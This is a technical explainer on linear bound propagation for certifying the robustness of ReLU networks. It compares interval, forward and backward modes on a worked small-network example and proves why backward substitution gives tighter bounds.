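# Forward, backward and hybrid modes of linear bound propagation and their computational cost

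## What does linear bound propagation compute, and why does it need bounds on hidden neurons?

Linear bound propagation computes guaranteed bounds on a neural network's output for all inputs in a known region. It finds one linear function of the input that stays below the output over that region and another that stays above it. The minimum of the lower function and the maximum of the upper one are easy to compute when the region is simple, and these two values bound the output. Researchers use the technique to verify trained networks and to train networks that are easier to verify.

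### The verification question

The usual case concerns a classifier. Suppose a network correctly labels an image of a handwritten 7, and every pixel may become slightly lighter or darker. The question is whether the network would label any of the resulting images differently. There are too many to check one by one. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, point out that an image from the standard MNIST collection of digits has 784 pixels, so even with only two permitted values per pixel there are 2⁷⁸⁴ images. An attack algorithm can find a misclassified image, but it cannot show that none exists, because a failed attack may have missed one. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, show an "eight" on which a standard attack with 200 steps and 10 restarts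 found no error, but exhaustive search found a perturbation of the permitted size that made the network classify it as a "two".

Exact methods exist for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, y) for an input y. A ReLU is linear on either side of zero, so once a solver fixes which side of zero each unit's input falls on, the whole network becomes linear and linear programming can decide the question. But n units can force a solver into 2ⁿ sub-problems in the worst case, as Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) note in *Reluplex*. They also argued that the problem is NP-complete, so an algorithm that is fast on every network is very unlikely to exist. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired gaps in that proof and showed that the problem stays NP-hard with a single hidden layer and a single output. It becomes solvable in polynomial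 time if the number of ReLUs is bounded, so the difficulty comes from the number of cases.

Approximating the answer is also hard in general. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the smallest label-changing perturbation, measured by the sum of its absolute changes, to within a factor of roughly ln n for a network with n neurons. Any fast method must therefore give poor bounds on some networks.

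Exact solvers have improved a great deal since Reluplex, which could need hours for one input to a network of 300 neurons, but they still time out on some problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports a test of α,β-CROWN, the winning tool, on 60,000 robustness questions about six image classifiers. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per question, 2,994 (about 5%) timed out, and for one classifier the share was 14.33%. These networks were trained for provable robustness, so other networks of similar size may well be harder to verify. α,β-CROWN splits a hard problem into pieces and bounds each piece by linear bound propagation, so fast bounds matter even when the goal is an exact answer.

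### A network and its linear bounds

A feed-forward ReLU network with m layers takes an input x with n₀ entries. Layer k has nₖ neurons, a weight matrix Wₖ with nₖ rows and nₖ₋₁ columns, and a bias vector bₖ. Starting from a₀ = x, the network computes

zₖ = Wₖaₖ₋₁ + bₖ for k = 1, …, m

aₖ = max(0, zₖ) for k = 1, …, m − 1

where the maximum applies to each entry separately. The output is f(x) = zₘ. The entries of zₖ in the hidden layers are the pre-activations, the numbers that enter the ReLUs.

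The input region here is a box containing every x whose entries each differ from those of a given point x₀ by at most the radius ε. For a classifier, we bound the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. This difference must stay positive throughout the box. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) note in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* that subtracting the rival's row of Wₘ from the correct class's row turns the difference into a single output, and that bounding this output directly gives a better result than bounding the two scores separately.

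For one such output, linear bound propagation finds vectors c and c′ and numbers d and d′ such that

c·x + d ≤ f(x) ≤ c′·x + d′ for every x in the box.

Turning these functions into numbers is the step called concretization. Each input entry can move independently to whichever end of its range makes the sum smaller or larger, so the answer takes one line:

minimum of c·x + d = c·x₀ + d − ε‖c‖₁, and maximum of c′·x + d′ = c′·x₀ + d′ + ε‖c′‖₁,

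where ‖c‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of c. If the minimum is positive, the rival class can never win and the proof is complete. If it is negative, nothing follows: the network may be at fault, or the bound may be too loose.

A small network from the appendix to Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, makes all this concrete. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons, one output and no biases:

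W₁ = [[2, 1], [−3, 4]], W₂ = [[4, −2], [2, 1]], W₃ = [−2, 1].

The box has centre x₀ = (0, 1) and radius 2, so x₁ runs from −2 to 2 and x₂ from −1 to 3. The first hidden neuron receives 2x₁ + x₂. Its value at the centre is 1 and the absolute weights sum to 3, so concretization gives 1 ± 2·3, or [−5, 7]. The second receives −3x₁ + 4x₂, which lies in 4 ± 2·7, or [−10, 18]. Both intervals are exact because no nonlinear function has been applied yet.

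### Two lines for each ReLU

The ReLUs are nonlinear, which makes it harder to bound the output by a linear function of the input. Suppose that the pre-activation y of some neuron lies between l and u for every input in the box. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always active and its output is y. If u ≤ 0, its output is always 0. In both cases the neuron is called stable, and replacing its ReLU with a linear function introduces no error because the ReLU is linear on [l, u].

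When l < 0 < u the neuron is unstable, and two different lines have to enclose it. The upper one runs through the points (l, 0) and (u, u), and the lower one through the origin:

αy ≤ max(0, y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l), with any slope α from 0 to 1.

Every such α gives a valid lower line, but the choice affects how tight the final bound is. In the example, the first hidden neuron has l = −5 and u = 7, so its upper line is (7/12)(y + 5). Substituting y = 2x₁ + x₂ gives an upper bound on the neuron's output that is linear in the input, roughly 1.17x₁ + 0.58x₂ + 2.92.

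The error introduced by the replacement depends on l and u. At y = 0 the ReLU outputs 0, while the upper line is at −lu/(u − l), which is 2.92 for the interval [−5, 7]. With looser bounds of [−10, 14] for the same neuron, the line would be at 5.83. When α = 0, the area between the two lines is ½u(u − l), a formula that Singh and colleagues use to choose between lower lines. Doubling both bounds therefore quadruples the area, in this case from 42 to 168. Loose bounds can also make a stable neuron look unstable. If the true range is [1, 3] and the bounds are exact, a single line matches the ReLU exactly, but with bounds of [−1, 5] the upper line is up to 5/6 above the ReLU.

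The upper line needs the bounds l and u because no line lies above max(0, y) for all real y. Such a line would need a slope of at least 1 far to the right and at most 0 far to the left. The bounds must hold for every input in the box, because the upper line runs below the ReLU outside [l, u] and a single input that puts y outside this range would invalidate the proof. Sampling some inputs and recording the extremes is therefore not enough, since other inputs could give values beyond them.

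The pre-activations of layer k are the outputs of a shorter network made of the first k layers, so bounding them is the same problem on a smaller network. Layer 1 is easy, as the example showed. Layer 2 needs lines for the ReLUs of layer 1, layer 3 needs lines for those of layers 1 and 2, and so on up to the output. A network may have ten outputs and many thousands of hidden neurons, in which case most of the work can go into bounding the hidden neurons. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, explain that tighter pre-activation bounds leave fewer neurons unstable and reduce the area between the lines for the remaining unstable ones. Loose bounds in an early layer loosen the intervals of the next layer, which in turn loosen its lines.

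### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest way to obtain a valid l and u for every neuron is interval bound propagation (IBP), which carries two numbers per neuron forward and no linear functions at all. In the form that Gowal and colleagues give, each layer starts from the centres μ and the radii r of the intervals that enter it. The layer's matrix W and bias b produce new ones by

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r,

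where |W| is the matrix of absolute values. The pre-activation bounds are then l = μ′ − r′ and u = μ′ + r′. A ReLU never decreases, so applying it to both ends gives the interval that enters the next layer. The whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice.

On the small network, the first layer gives [−5, 7] and [−10, 18] as before, and the ReLUs cut these to [0, 7] and [0, 18]. These have centres (3.5, 9) and radii (3.5, 9). In the second layer the centres become −4 and 16 and the radii 32 and 16. After the next ReLUs the same rule gives the output a centre of −12 and a radius of 44. A network this small also permits an exact calculation, by splitting the box according to which neurons are active:

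| Quantity | IBP | True range |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, first neuron | [−5, 7] | [−5, 7] |
| Layer 1, second neuron | [−10, 18] | [−10, 18] |
| Layer 2, first neuron | [−36, 28] | [−36, 22] |
| Layer 2, second neuron | [0, 32] | [0, 20] |
| Output | [−56, 32] | [−33, 18.86] |

The output reaches its true minimum at the input (2, 1.5) and its true maximum at (6/7, 3). The IBP interval for the output is 88 wide, while the true range is only 51.86 wide. IBP therefore can't prove that the output never exceeds 25, although this is true.

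The slack comes from treating neurons as if they varied independently. Reaching −56 would require the first neuron of layer 2 to output 28 while the second outputs 0. No input does this, because the first neuron can reach 28 only if the first activation of layer 1 equals 7, and the second neuron, which receives twice that activation plus a non-negative number, then outputs at least 14. Intervals don't record this dependence between neurons. Linear functions of the input retain part of it, because terms that two neurons share can cancel when a later layer subtracts one neuron from the other.

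IBP is still useful for computing the l and u that the relaxation lines need, though its looseness affects some neurons more than others. For the first neuron of layer 2, the IBP interval [−36, 28] puts the upper line 15.75 above the ReLU at y = 0, compared with 13.66 for the true range. For the second, IBP gives an upper bound of 32 instead of the true 20, but this does no harm because the lower bound is 0, so the neuron is stable and its line is exact for any u.

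### The main methods

Three methods from 2018 and 2019 became the model for later work. Fast-Lin, which Weng and colleagues published in April 2018, encloses each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l). On small networks it certified perturbation sizes within a factor of two to three of the exact limit, more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex. CROWN, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in November 2018, lets the two slopes differ and extends the method to other activation functions such as the sigmoid. On large ReLU networks it certified perturbations up to 26% larger than Fast-Lin did. DeepPoly, which Singh and colleagues introduced in January 2019, came out of program analysis and also accounts for floating-point rounding, but LeCates and Wu treat its analysis as equivalent to CROWN's.

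All three start from the quantity to be bounded and work back to the input, and they do the same for the hidden layers to obtain l and u. The same relaxation lines can also be composed forward from the input. In 2020, Xu and colleagues described both a backward and a forward mode for networks of arbitrary structure.

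## How do the forward and backward passes work?

Once every nonlinear unit has its two lines, substitution gives a bound on the whole network. The forward pass substitutes from the input upwards and keeps two linear functions of the input for every neuron. The backward pass starts with the quantity of interest, usually an output, and rewrites it in terms of earlier layers until only the input remains. In both passes, the sign of each coefficient determines which bound to substitute, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. For example, an upper bound on −2a needs a lower bound on a.

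It helps to write the lines of a whole layer at once. For layer k,

Sₖzₖ + sₖ ≤ aₖ ≤ Tₖzₖ + tₖ,

where the diagonal matrices Sₖ and Tₖ hold the lower and upper slopes, and the vectors sₖ and tₖ hold the intercepts. For ReLUs, these are the slopes and intercepts of the lines given earlier. Other activation functions fit the same form with different entries.

### The forward pass

At layer k the forward pass holds matrices Pₖ and Qₖ and vectors pₖ and qₖ such that

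Pₖx + pₖ ≤ zₖ ≤ Qₖx + qₖ for every x in the box.

The primed letters P′ₖ, p′ₖ, Q′ₖ and q′ₖ play the same role for the activations aₖ. Since a₀ is the input, P′₀ and Q′₀ are the identity matrix, and p′₀ and q′₀ are zero.

To cross an affine layer, split its weights into Wₖ⁺, which keeps the positive entries and has zeros elsewhere, and Wₖ⁻, which keeps the negative ones. A positive weight passes a lower function on to a lower function. A negative weight needs the opposite function:

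Pₖ = Wₖ⁺P′ₖ₋₁ + Wₖ⁻Q′ₖ₋₁ and pₖ = Wₖ⁺p′ₖ₋₁ + Wₖ⁻q′ₖ₋₁ + bₖ

Qₖ = Wₖ⁺Q′ₖ₋₁ + Wₖ⁻P′ₖ₋₁ and qₖ = Wₖ⁺q′ₖ₋₁ + Wₖ⁻p′ₖ₋₁ + bₖ

Concretization then turns these functions into the pre-activation bounds of layer k:

lₖ = Pₖx₀ + pₖ − ε‖Pₖ‖₁ and uₖ = Qₖx₀ + qₖ + ε‖Qₖ‖₁,

with the norm taken for each row separately. These numbers fix the lines of layer k, and the lines carry the functions through the nonlinear units:

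P′ₖ = SₖPₖ and p′ₖ = Sₖpₖ + sₖ

Q′ₖ = TₖQₖ and q′ₖ = Tₖqₖ + tₖ

The last two formulas assume that no slope is negative, which is always true of ReLUs. For functions that can decrease, such as the square or the reciprocal, Xu and colleagues give a general rule that swaps the lower and upper functions wherever a slope is negative. They also point out that IBP is a degenerate case of linear bounds. If every line is horizontal, at heights max(0, l) and max(0, u), the forward pass reduces to IBP, because the bounds no longer depend on x after the first activation.

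The following calculation uses the small network from the earlier example, with weights W₁ = [[2, 1], [−3, 4]], W₂ = [[4, −2], [2, 1]] and W₃ = [−2, 1], and an input region with centre (0, 1) and radius 2. It uses the lower slope 0 for every unstable neuron, as Xu and colleagues do. The entries below are rounded to two decimals, but the final bounds come from exact fractions.

The first layer is exact, so P₁ = Q₁ = W₁ and p₁ = q₁ = 0. Its pre-activation bounds are [−5, 7] and [−10, 18] as before, so both neurons are unstable. The upper slopes are 7/12 and 18/28, or 0.58 and 0.64, and the upper intercepts are 2.92 and 6.43. After the ReLUs:

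Q′₁ = [[1.17, 0.58], [−1.93, 2.57]] and q′₁ = (2.92, 6.43)

P′₁ = [[0, 0], [0, 0]] and p′₁ = (0, 0)

The only negative weight in the second layer is the −2 by which its first neuron multiplies the second activation. The affine step gives

Q₂ = [[4.67, 2.33], [0.40, 3.74]] and q₂ = (11.67, 12.26)

P₂ = [[3.86, −5.14], [0, 0]] and p₂ = (−12.86, 0)

For the first neuron, the upper function equals 14 at the centre and its coefficients sum to 7 in absolute value, so the upper bound is 14 + 2·7 = 28. The lower function gives −18 − 2·9 = −36. The second neuron lies in [0, 24.29], an improvement on IBP's [0, 32]. (The published calculation prints 24 here, a rounding of 24 2/7.) The second neuron is stable, so its ReLU changes nothing. The first has upper slope 28/64 = 0.4375 and upper intercept 15.75:

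Q′₂ = [[2.04, 1.02], [0.40, 3.74]] and q′₂ = (20.85, 12.26)

P′₂ = [[0, 0], [0, 0]] and p′₂ = (0, 0)

The output subtracts twice the first activation and adds the second. Its upper function therefore combines the lower function of the first neuron with the upper function of the second, and its lower function does the reverse:

Q₃ = [0.40, 3.74] and q₃ = 12.26

P₃ = [−4.08, −2.04] and p₃ = −41.71

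The upper function equals 16 at the centre and can rise by 8.29, so its maximum is 24.29. The lower function equals −43.75 at the centre and can fall by 12.25, so its minimum is −56.

### The backward pass

A matrix C specifies what the backward pass should bound. Each row of C describes one linear combination of the outputs. For a classifier with ten classes, C can have nine rows, each with a 1 for the correct class and a −1 for one incorrect class. LeCates and Wu attach C to the network as an extra affine layer. When the user asks for bounds on the outputs themselves, C is the identity matrix.

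For a lower bound, the pass keeps a coefficient matrix and a vector of constants d that together satisfy

Cf(x) ≥ Aₖzₖ + d for every x in the box.

It starts at the output with Aₘ = C and d = 0, where the inequality is an equality. Replacing zₖ by Wₖaₖ₋₁ + bₖ gives coefficients on the activations one layer down:

Bₖ₋₁ = AₖWₖ, and d grows by Aₖbₖ.

This step loses nothing and needs no split by sign, because an affine layer is an equality. The ReLUs come next. Where a neuron's activation has a positive coefficient, a lower bound on the sum needs the neuron's lower line, and where the coefficient is negative it needs the upper line. Writing Bₖ⁺ and Bₖ⁻ for the positive and negative parts of Bₖ,

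Aₖ = Bₖ⁺Sₖ + Bₖ⁻Tₖ, and d grows by Bₖ⁺sₖ + Bₖ⁻tₖ.

The two steps alternate down to the input, where the remaining coefficient matrix is B₀ = A₁W₁. The pass concretizes only at this point, giving the lower bound B₀x₀ + d − ε‖B₀‖₁, with the norm taken separately for each row of B₀.

An upper bound uses the same steps with the two lines swapped at every neuron. It needs its own coefficient matrix because the swap changes the slopes that multiply each column. But Zhang and colleagues note that the parallel lines in Fast-Lin make the two matrices identical, so only the constants differ.

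Each replacement involves only one nonlinear unit and the sign of one coefficient, but the resulting bound holds for the whole network. *GEAR* (2026), a paper on a solver for nonlinear optimisation problems, proves this by induction from the output towards the input. For a lower bound, the starting expression equals the output and each replacement either decreases it or leaves it unchanged, so the final function of x never exceeds the output.

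These replacements require S and T, which depend on the pre-activation bounds of every hidden layer. The forward pass computes those bounds as it goes, but the backward pass needs them before it starts. They can come from IBP or from the forward pass. The full backward method instead computes them with additional backward passes, one for each hidden layer from the first to the last. The pass for layer k starts from the identity matrix with nₖ rows, one for each neuron that needs bounds. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) calls the full backward method the simplest and tightest option.

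On the small network, the pass for the output can reuse the bounds that the forward pass found. Further backward passes would yield the same intervals, because only one layer of ReLUs lies below the second hidden layer. With a single output, C is the number 1, and each coefficient matrix is a single row:

| Stage | Lower bound: coefficients | Lower bound: constant | Upper bound: coefficients | Upper bound: constant |
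|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a₂, after W₃ | [−2, 1] | 0 | [−2, 1] | 0 |
| On z₂, after the ReLU lines | [−0.875, 1] | −31.5 | [0, 1] | 0 |
| On a₁, after W₂ | [−1.5, 2.75] | −31.5 | [2, 1] | 0 |
| On z₁, after the ReLU lines | [−0.875, 0] | −35.875 | [1.17, 0.64] | 12.26 |
| On x, after W₁ | [−1.75, −0.875] | −35.875 | [0.40, 3.74] | 12.26 |

For the lower bound, the first neuron of layer 2 has coefficient −2, so it takes its upper line. Its coefficient becomes −2 · 0.4375 = −0.875, and the constant gains −2 · 15.75 = −31.5. The second neuron is stable and keeps its coefficient of 1. Multiplying [−0.875, 1] by W₂ gives −3.5 + 2 = −1.5 for the first activation of layer 1 and 1.75 + 1 = 2.75 for the second. The first neuron therefore takes its upper line and the second its lower line, which is zero, so the second neuron drops out of the bound. The final function equals −36.75 at the centre and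 can fall by 2 · 2.625 = 5.25, so the lower bound is −42.

The upper bound comes out exactly as in the forward pass, at 170/7. Xu and colleagues print this as 24.29 for one mode and 24.28 for the other, which is only a difference in rounding. Their other bounds for the output agree with the calculation here:

| Method | Lower bound on the output | Upper bound on the output |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | −56 | 32 |
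| Forward mode | −56 | 24.29 |
| Backward mode | −42 | 24.29 |
| True range | −33 | 18.86 |

Both linear modes can prove that the output never exceeds 25, which IBP could not do. The forward mode's lower bound is no better than IBP's. The backward mode gives a tighter one because it adds up all of a neuron's contributions before choosing a line for that neuron.

Part of the remaining slack comes from the choice of lines, and the lower line can have a slope other than 0. Zhang and colleagues use slope 1 when u ≥ |l| and slope 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lines. In this network, their rule gives both neurons of layer 1 a slope of 1. The first neuron of layer 2 then gets the interval [−40, 38.67], which is wider than the [−36, 28] found with slope 0. Minimising the area at each neuron is a reasonable heuristic, but it does not guarantee the tightest bounds in later layers.

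### Networks with branches

Many networks branch rather than forming a single chain of layers. A residual network adds the input of a block of layers to that block's output, so one set of activations travels along two routes. Branches also appear when the computation being bounded includes more than a network. Li and colleagues verify controllers with a Lyapunov function V, a measure of distance from the desired state that must fall at every step. They bound V(x) minus V at the next state, so x enters directly and also through the controller and the model of the system.

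Each early extension of linear bounds beyond feed-forward networks needed its own derivation and code. Xu and colleagues replaced these with one procedure that works for any computational graph. A computational graph is a network of operations without loops, in which each node computes a vector from the nodes that feed into it. Each type of operation has one function for the forward mode and one for the backward mode.

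The forward function takes the linear bounds of a node's inputs and returns linear bounds for the node itself. The algorithm calls itself on any input that has no bounds yet, so it computes bounds starting from the graph's inputs. Branches need no special handling because every bound is a function of the same x.

In backward mode, each node i has a coefficient matrix Aᵢ, and the lower bound on the target node o has the form

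hₒ(x) ≥ Σᵢ Aᵢhᵢ(x) + d,

where hᵢ(x) is the value of node i. At first Aₒ is the identity and every other matrix is zero. Processing node i removes its term from the sum. The backward function for its operation converts Aᵢ into one matrix for each node that feeds i, together with a constant. The algorithm adds these matrices to whatever those nodes have already collected, adds the constant to d, and sets Aᵢ to zero. When it stops, only the inputs still have coefficients. An operation with two variable inputs also fits the scheme. For a product xy whose factors have lower limits lₓ and l_y, for example, Li and colleagues use the lower bound l_y·x + lₓ·y − lₓl_y, which sends one coefficient to each factor.

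The backward pass must process all of a node's successors, the nodes that use its output, before the node itself, so that it can first add up the coefficients they pass back. Suppose a ReLU with input y in [−1, 1] and lower slope 0 feeds two branches, which pass back the coefficients 2 and −3. Their sum is −1, so the ReLU takes its upper line (y + 1)/2, and its contribution is at least −1. Processing the coefficients separately would put the 2 on the lower line and the −3 on the upper line, which only guarantees a contribution of at least −3. That bound is valid but looser, and the algorithm would have to process everything below the node twice. In a chain of layers, the product AₖWₖ performs this addition automatically.

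Xu and colleagues enforce the order with counters. A preliminary search backwards from the target sets each node's counter to the number of its successors that the target depends on. Each processed node lowers the counters of the nodes that feed it, and a node joins the queue when its counter reaches zero. Leaving out the other successors matters for hidden neurons, because a pass that bounds one never processes the layers above it, and a counter that included nodes in those layers would never reach zero.

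LeCates and Wu use the same technique in their tool Luna. A fixed reverse topological order by definition places every node after all of its successors, and the correctness proof of Xu and colleagues numbers the nodes this way. LeCates and Wu therefore seem to be mistaken when they write that such an order would not be enough because it might reach a node before its successors have finished. Plain breadth-first search can fail in this way, when a short route reaches a node before a longer one does. Luna also passes constants down along the edges of the graph, so a node with several inputs must send its constant to only one of them. Otherwise the constant would be counted once for each route when the routes merge.

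The library auto_LiRPA, which Xu and colleagues released with their paper, implements these procedures for models written in PyTorch. A user writes the ordinary computation, and the library builds the graph and derives the bounds. auto_LiRPA's *API Usage* describes the three functions behind each operation:

- `interval_propagate` computes IBP bounds.
- `bound_forward` returns lower and upper coefficients with respect to the input, along with their constants. The coefficient arrays have one dimension as long as the number of perturbed input entries. Inputs that stay fixed, normally including the weights, count as constants and take up no room there.
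- `bound_backward` receives the coefficient matrices that have reached the node, one for the lower bound and one for the upper. It reads the pre-activation bounds stored with the node's inputs and returns a pair of matrices for each input, plus the constants. If the user wants only one side of the bound, the matrix for the other can be absent.

The solver in *GEAR* adds operations of its own by supplying the same three functions.

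### The relation to automatic differentiation

Automatic differentiation, the standard way to compute derivatives of a program, also has two modes. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey, explains both. Forward mode computes each intermediate value together with its derivative with respect to one chosen input. Reverse mode first runs the program and records the intermediate values, then works back from one chosen output to compute its derivative with respect to each of them. Backpropagation is reverse mode applied to a network's error during training.

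The derivatives of all outputs with respect to all inputs form a table called the Jacobian. A forward run yields one column of it and a reverse run yields one row. For a chain of layers, the Jacobian is a product of matrices. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, counts the work needed to multiply these matrices starting from either end. The running product has one column per input if the multiplication starts at the input, and one row per output if it starts at the output. Reverse mode therefore takes less computation when there are more inputs than outputs.

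The coefficient matrices in linear bound propagation have the same shapes as the derivative matrices in forward and reverse automatic differentiation. At layer k, the forward pass has a matrix with nₖ rows and n₀ columns, while the backward pass has one with nₖ columns and as many rows as C. For an image classifier with 784 inputs and ten classes, the forward matrix has 784 columns, and the backward matrix has nine rows if C compares the true class with each of the others. Running time grows with the number of inputs in the forward pass and with the number of rows of C in the backward pass. Where the network branches, backward bound propagation adds the contributions that reach a value from all of its successors, as reverse differentiation does.

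On the small network, reverse differentiation and the backward pass for the upper bound give the same coefficients until they reach the ReLUs of layer 1. At the centre (0, 1), both ReLUs of layer 1 are active, but only the second one in layer 2 is. Reverse differentiation starts from W₃ = [−2, 1] and multiplies by the layer 2 slopes of 0 and 1 to get [0, 1]. Multiplying by W₂ gives [2, 1], the layer 1 slopes of 1 leave this unchanged, and multiplying by W₁ gives the gradient [1, 6]. The backward pass also reaches [2, 1], but its bound must hold across the whole box, where both neurons of layer 1 are unstable. It therefore uses slopes of 0.58 and 0.64 instead of 1 and 1, and the result is [0.40, 3.74].

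Forward and backward differentiation return the same Jacobian because matrix multiplication gives the same product whichever end it starts from. Linear bounds can differ between the two directions because the sign of each coefficient determines whether a lower or an upper bound is substituted. In the forward pass, these coefficients are the weights of a single layer, while in the backward pass they already combine all the layers above. This is why the values −56 and −42 differ, although they come from the same lines and the same pre-activation bounds.

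Reverse differentiation needs one ordinary run of the network at one input before it can work backwards, whereas a backward bound pass needs pre-activation bounds for the whole box. Li and colleagues liken the runtime of bound propagation to that of a normal gradient pass. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020), which adapts DeepPoly to graphics processors, says the backward method needs more computation and memory than backpropagation. Both can be right, because the comparison by Li and colleagues fits a single pass for one output with the pre-activation bounds already computed. DeepPoly runs a pass from every layer, and a hidden convolutional layer can have orders of magnitude more neurons than the output layer, where backpropagation starts.

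## Why is the backward pass usually tighter, and when do the two agree?

On the small network, the forward pass gave a lower bound of −56 and the backward pass gave a tighter one of −42. The backward pass adds up a hidden neuron's contributions to the output before choosing the neuron's upper or lower line. The forward pass doesn't do this, so it can use the upper line on one route to the output and the lower line on another.

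Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz (2022), in *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification*, trace this kind of loss to the dependency problem, which also loosens IBP: related quantities are treated as if they were independent. Using linear functions of the input solves the problem for the inputs, since each input entry ends up with a single net coefficient, but not for hidden neurons. A forward bound can assume that a hidden neuron's output lies on two different lines at once, which is impossible because a real neuron has only one output at a time.

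### The loss at each neuron

The size of the loss follows from a short proof. Suppose the backward pass is computing a lower bound on one output, and let L(x) and U(x) be the lower and upper bounds that the forward pass finds for a neuron. At every stage, the backward pass has a linear expression in the neurons of one layer. The *forward value* of this expression is the function of x we get by replacing each neuron with its L(x) if its coefficient is positive and with its U(x) if its coefficient is negative.

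When the backward pass starts, the expression is the output itself, so its forward value is the lower function that the forward pass computes. When the backward pass ends, the expression contains only inputs. The lower and upper functions of an input are both the input itself, so the forward value is now the lower function that the backward pass computes. The difference between these two lower functions is therefore the total change in the forward value during the backward pass.

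Crossing a ReLU layer does not change the bound obtained by substituting the forward pass's linear functions into the backward expression. Before the step, a neuron whose activation has a coefficient b > 0 contributes b·L(x), where L(x) is the forward pass's lower function for that activation. The backward pass then replaces the activation by its lower line. The forward pass built L(x) by inserting the lower function of the pre-activation into the same line, so the contribution is still b·L(x). The same argument applies to b < 0 with the upper line. It assumes non-negative slopes, so that the coefficient keeps its sign. The equality also holds for negative slopes, because the forward pass then swaps the lower and upper functions of the pre-activation.

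Crossing an affine layer can increase the forward value. A neuron below that layer receives one contribution from each neuron above it, namely the coefficient of the upper neuron times the connecting weight. Let the positive contributions add up to M and the negative ones to −N. Then the neuron's part of the forward value is

before the step: M·L(x) − N·U(x)

after the step: (M − N)·L(x) if M ≥ N, and (M − N)·U(x) if M < N.

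In both cases the second expression minus the first is

min(M, N)·(U(x) − L(x)),

which is never negative in the box, because the neuron's true activation lies between L(x) and U(x). Adding these amounts over all hidden neurons gives an exact relation between the two modes:

backward lower function = forward lower function + Σ min(M, N)·(U(x) − L(x)).

The backward function is therefore at least as high as the forward function everywhere in the box, and so its minimum is at least as high too. The same argument works for upper bounds with the signs reversed, so the backward bound is never looser when both passes use the same lines.

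On the small network, the backward pass for the lower bound reaches the second hidden layer with coefficients −0.875 and 1 on the pre-activations. The first neuron of layer 1 feeds into these pre-activations with weights 4 and 2, so its contributions are −3.5 and 2. This gives M = 2 and N = 3.5, and forward mode loses twice the gap between the neuron's two bounding functions. The second neuron of layer 1 has contributions 1.75 and 1, which do not cancel because both are positive. No other hidden neuron has contributions of both signs.

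The first neuron has the lower function 0 and the upper function (7/12)(2x₁ + x₂ + 5). Adding twice the gap between them, 2.33x₁ + 1.17x₂ + 5.83, to the forward function −4.08x₁ − 2.04x₂ − 41.71 gives the backward function −1.75x₁ − 0.875x₂ − 35.875, up to rounding. The forward and backward functions are both smallest at the corner (2, 3), where the gap is 7. The forward bound of −56 is therefore 2·7 = 14 lower than the backward bound of −42.

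In other networks, the two functions may have their minima at different corners. The final bound then improves by at most the value of the sum at the corner where the forward function is smallest, and possibly by much less.

### When the modes agree

The formula shows that the modes agree when no hidden neuron has both M and N above zero, or when there is no gap between the functions of any neuron that does. The upper bound on the small network is an example. The first neuron of layer 2 has a negative coefficient, so the upper bound uses its lower line. That line has slope 0, so the neuron drops out, leaving contributions of 2 and 1 in layer 1. Both modes give an upper bound of 24.29.

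With only one layer of ReLUs, each hidden neuron reaches an output through a single weight, so it has no contributions of opposite sign to cancel. The inputs receive contributions of both signs, but their lower and upper linear bounds are identical.

Cancellation is also why it helps to bound the difference between two class scores directly, even in such a shallow network. Suppose a hidden neuron feeds the correct class with weight 3 and a rival class with weight 2, so its net weight in the difference is 1. A forward pass that bounds the two scores separately and then subtracts them uses both of the neuron's lines, which makes the bound looser by twice the gap between them.

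The modes also agree if all weights after the first layer are non-negative, because every contribution then has the same sign. If every ReLU is stable, the lower and upper functions are equal throughout the network and both modes compute the output exactly.

Most networks have weights of both signs and several hidden layers, so cancellation is common. The full backward method also gains from using backward passes for the pre-activation bounds, because tighter bounds there can improve the relaxation lines. The proof above leaves out this effect because it assumes both modes use the same lines.

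### What the backward pass still loses

The full backward method gives the tightest bound that the chosen lines allow. In the relaxed network, each activation can take any value between its two lines, and the sign of its net coefficient determines which line is worse for the bound. The backward pass uses that line at every neuron, so the relaxed network attains the bound. Any remaining slack comes from replacing the ReLUs with pairs of lines.

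*On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification* (Zelazny, Wu et al., 2022) gives a simple example. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, vary between −1 and 1, and a neuron adds the activations max(0, x₁ + x₂) and max(0, x₁ − x₂). Both pre-activations lie in [−2, 2], so the linear upper bounds on the activations are ½(x₁ + x₂ + 2) and ½(x₁ − x₂ + 2). Their sum is x₁ + 2, which gives an upper bound of 3, while the true maximum is 2.

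Each line touches its ReLU only where the pre-activation is −2 or 2. No input puts both pre-activations at these values. If x₁ + x₂ = 2, for example, then x₁ = x₂ = 1 and x₁ − x₂ = 0, and the other cases fail similarly. The combined function x₁ + 2 is at least 1 too high at every input in the box, and Zelazny and colleagues call such a bound detached. Subtracting 1 leaves a valid function whose maximum is exactly 2. Their method, DeepMIP, uses an integer programming solver to bound the error during back-substitution, then shifts the linear function accordingly.

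Choosing better lines for individual neurons can tighten the bounds only so far. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) unifies earlier verifiers based on linear programming in a framework of layer-by-layer relaxations. In its experiments, even the optimal convex relaxation in this framework did not give tight bounds on the robust error.

### Methods between the two modes

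A backward pass can stop before it reaches the input. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Lyu et al., 2021) defines a family of methods called Relaxed-CROWN-v, in which each pass goes back at most v layers. The pass then substitutes linear functions of the input that earlier passes found for the neurons at that depth.

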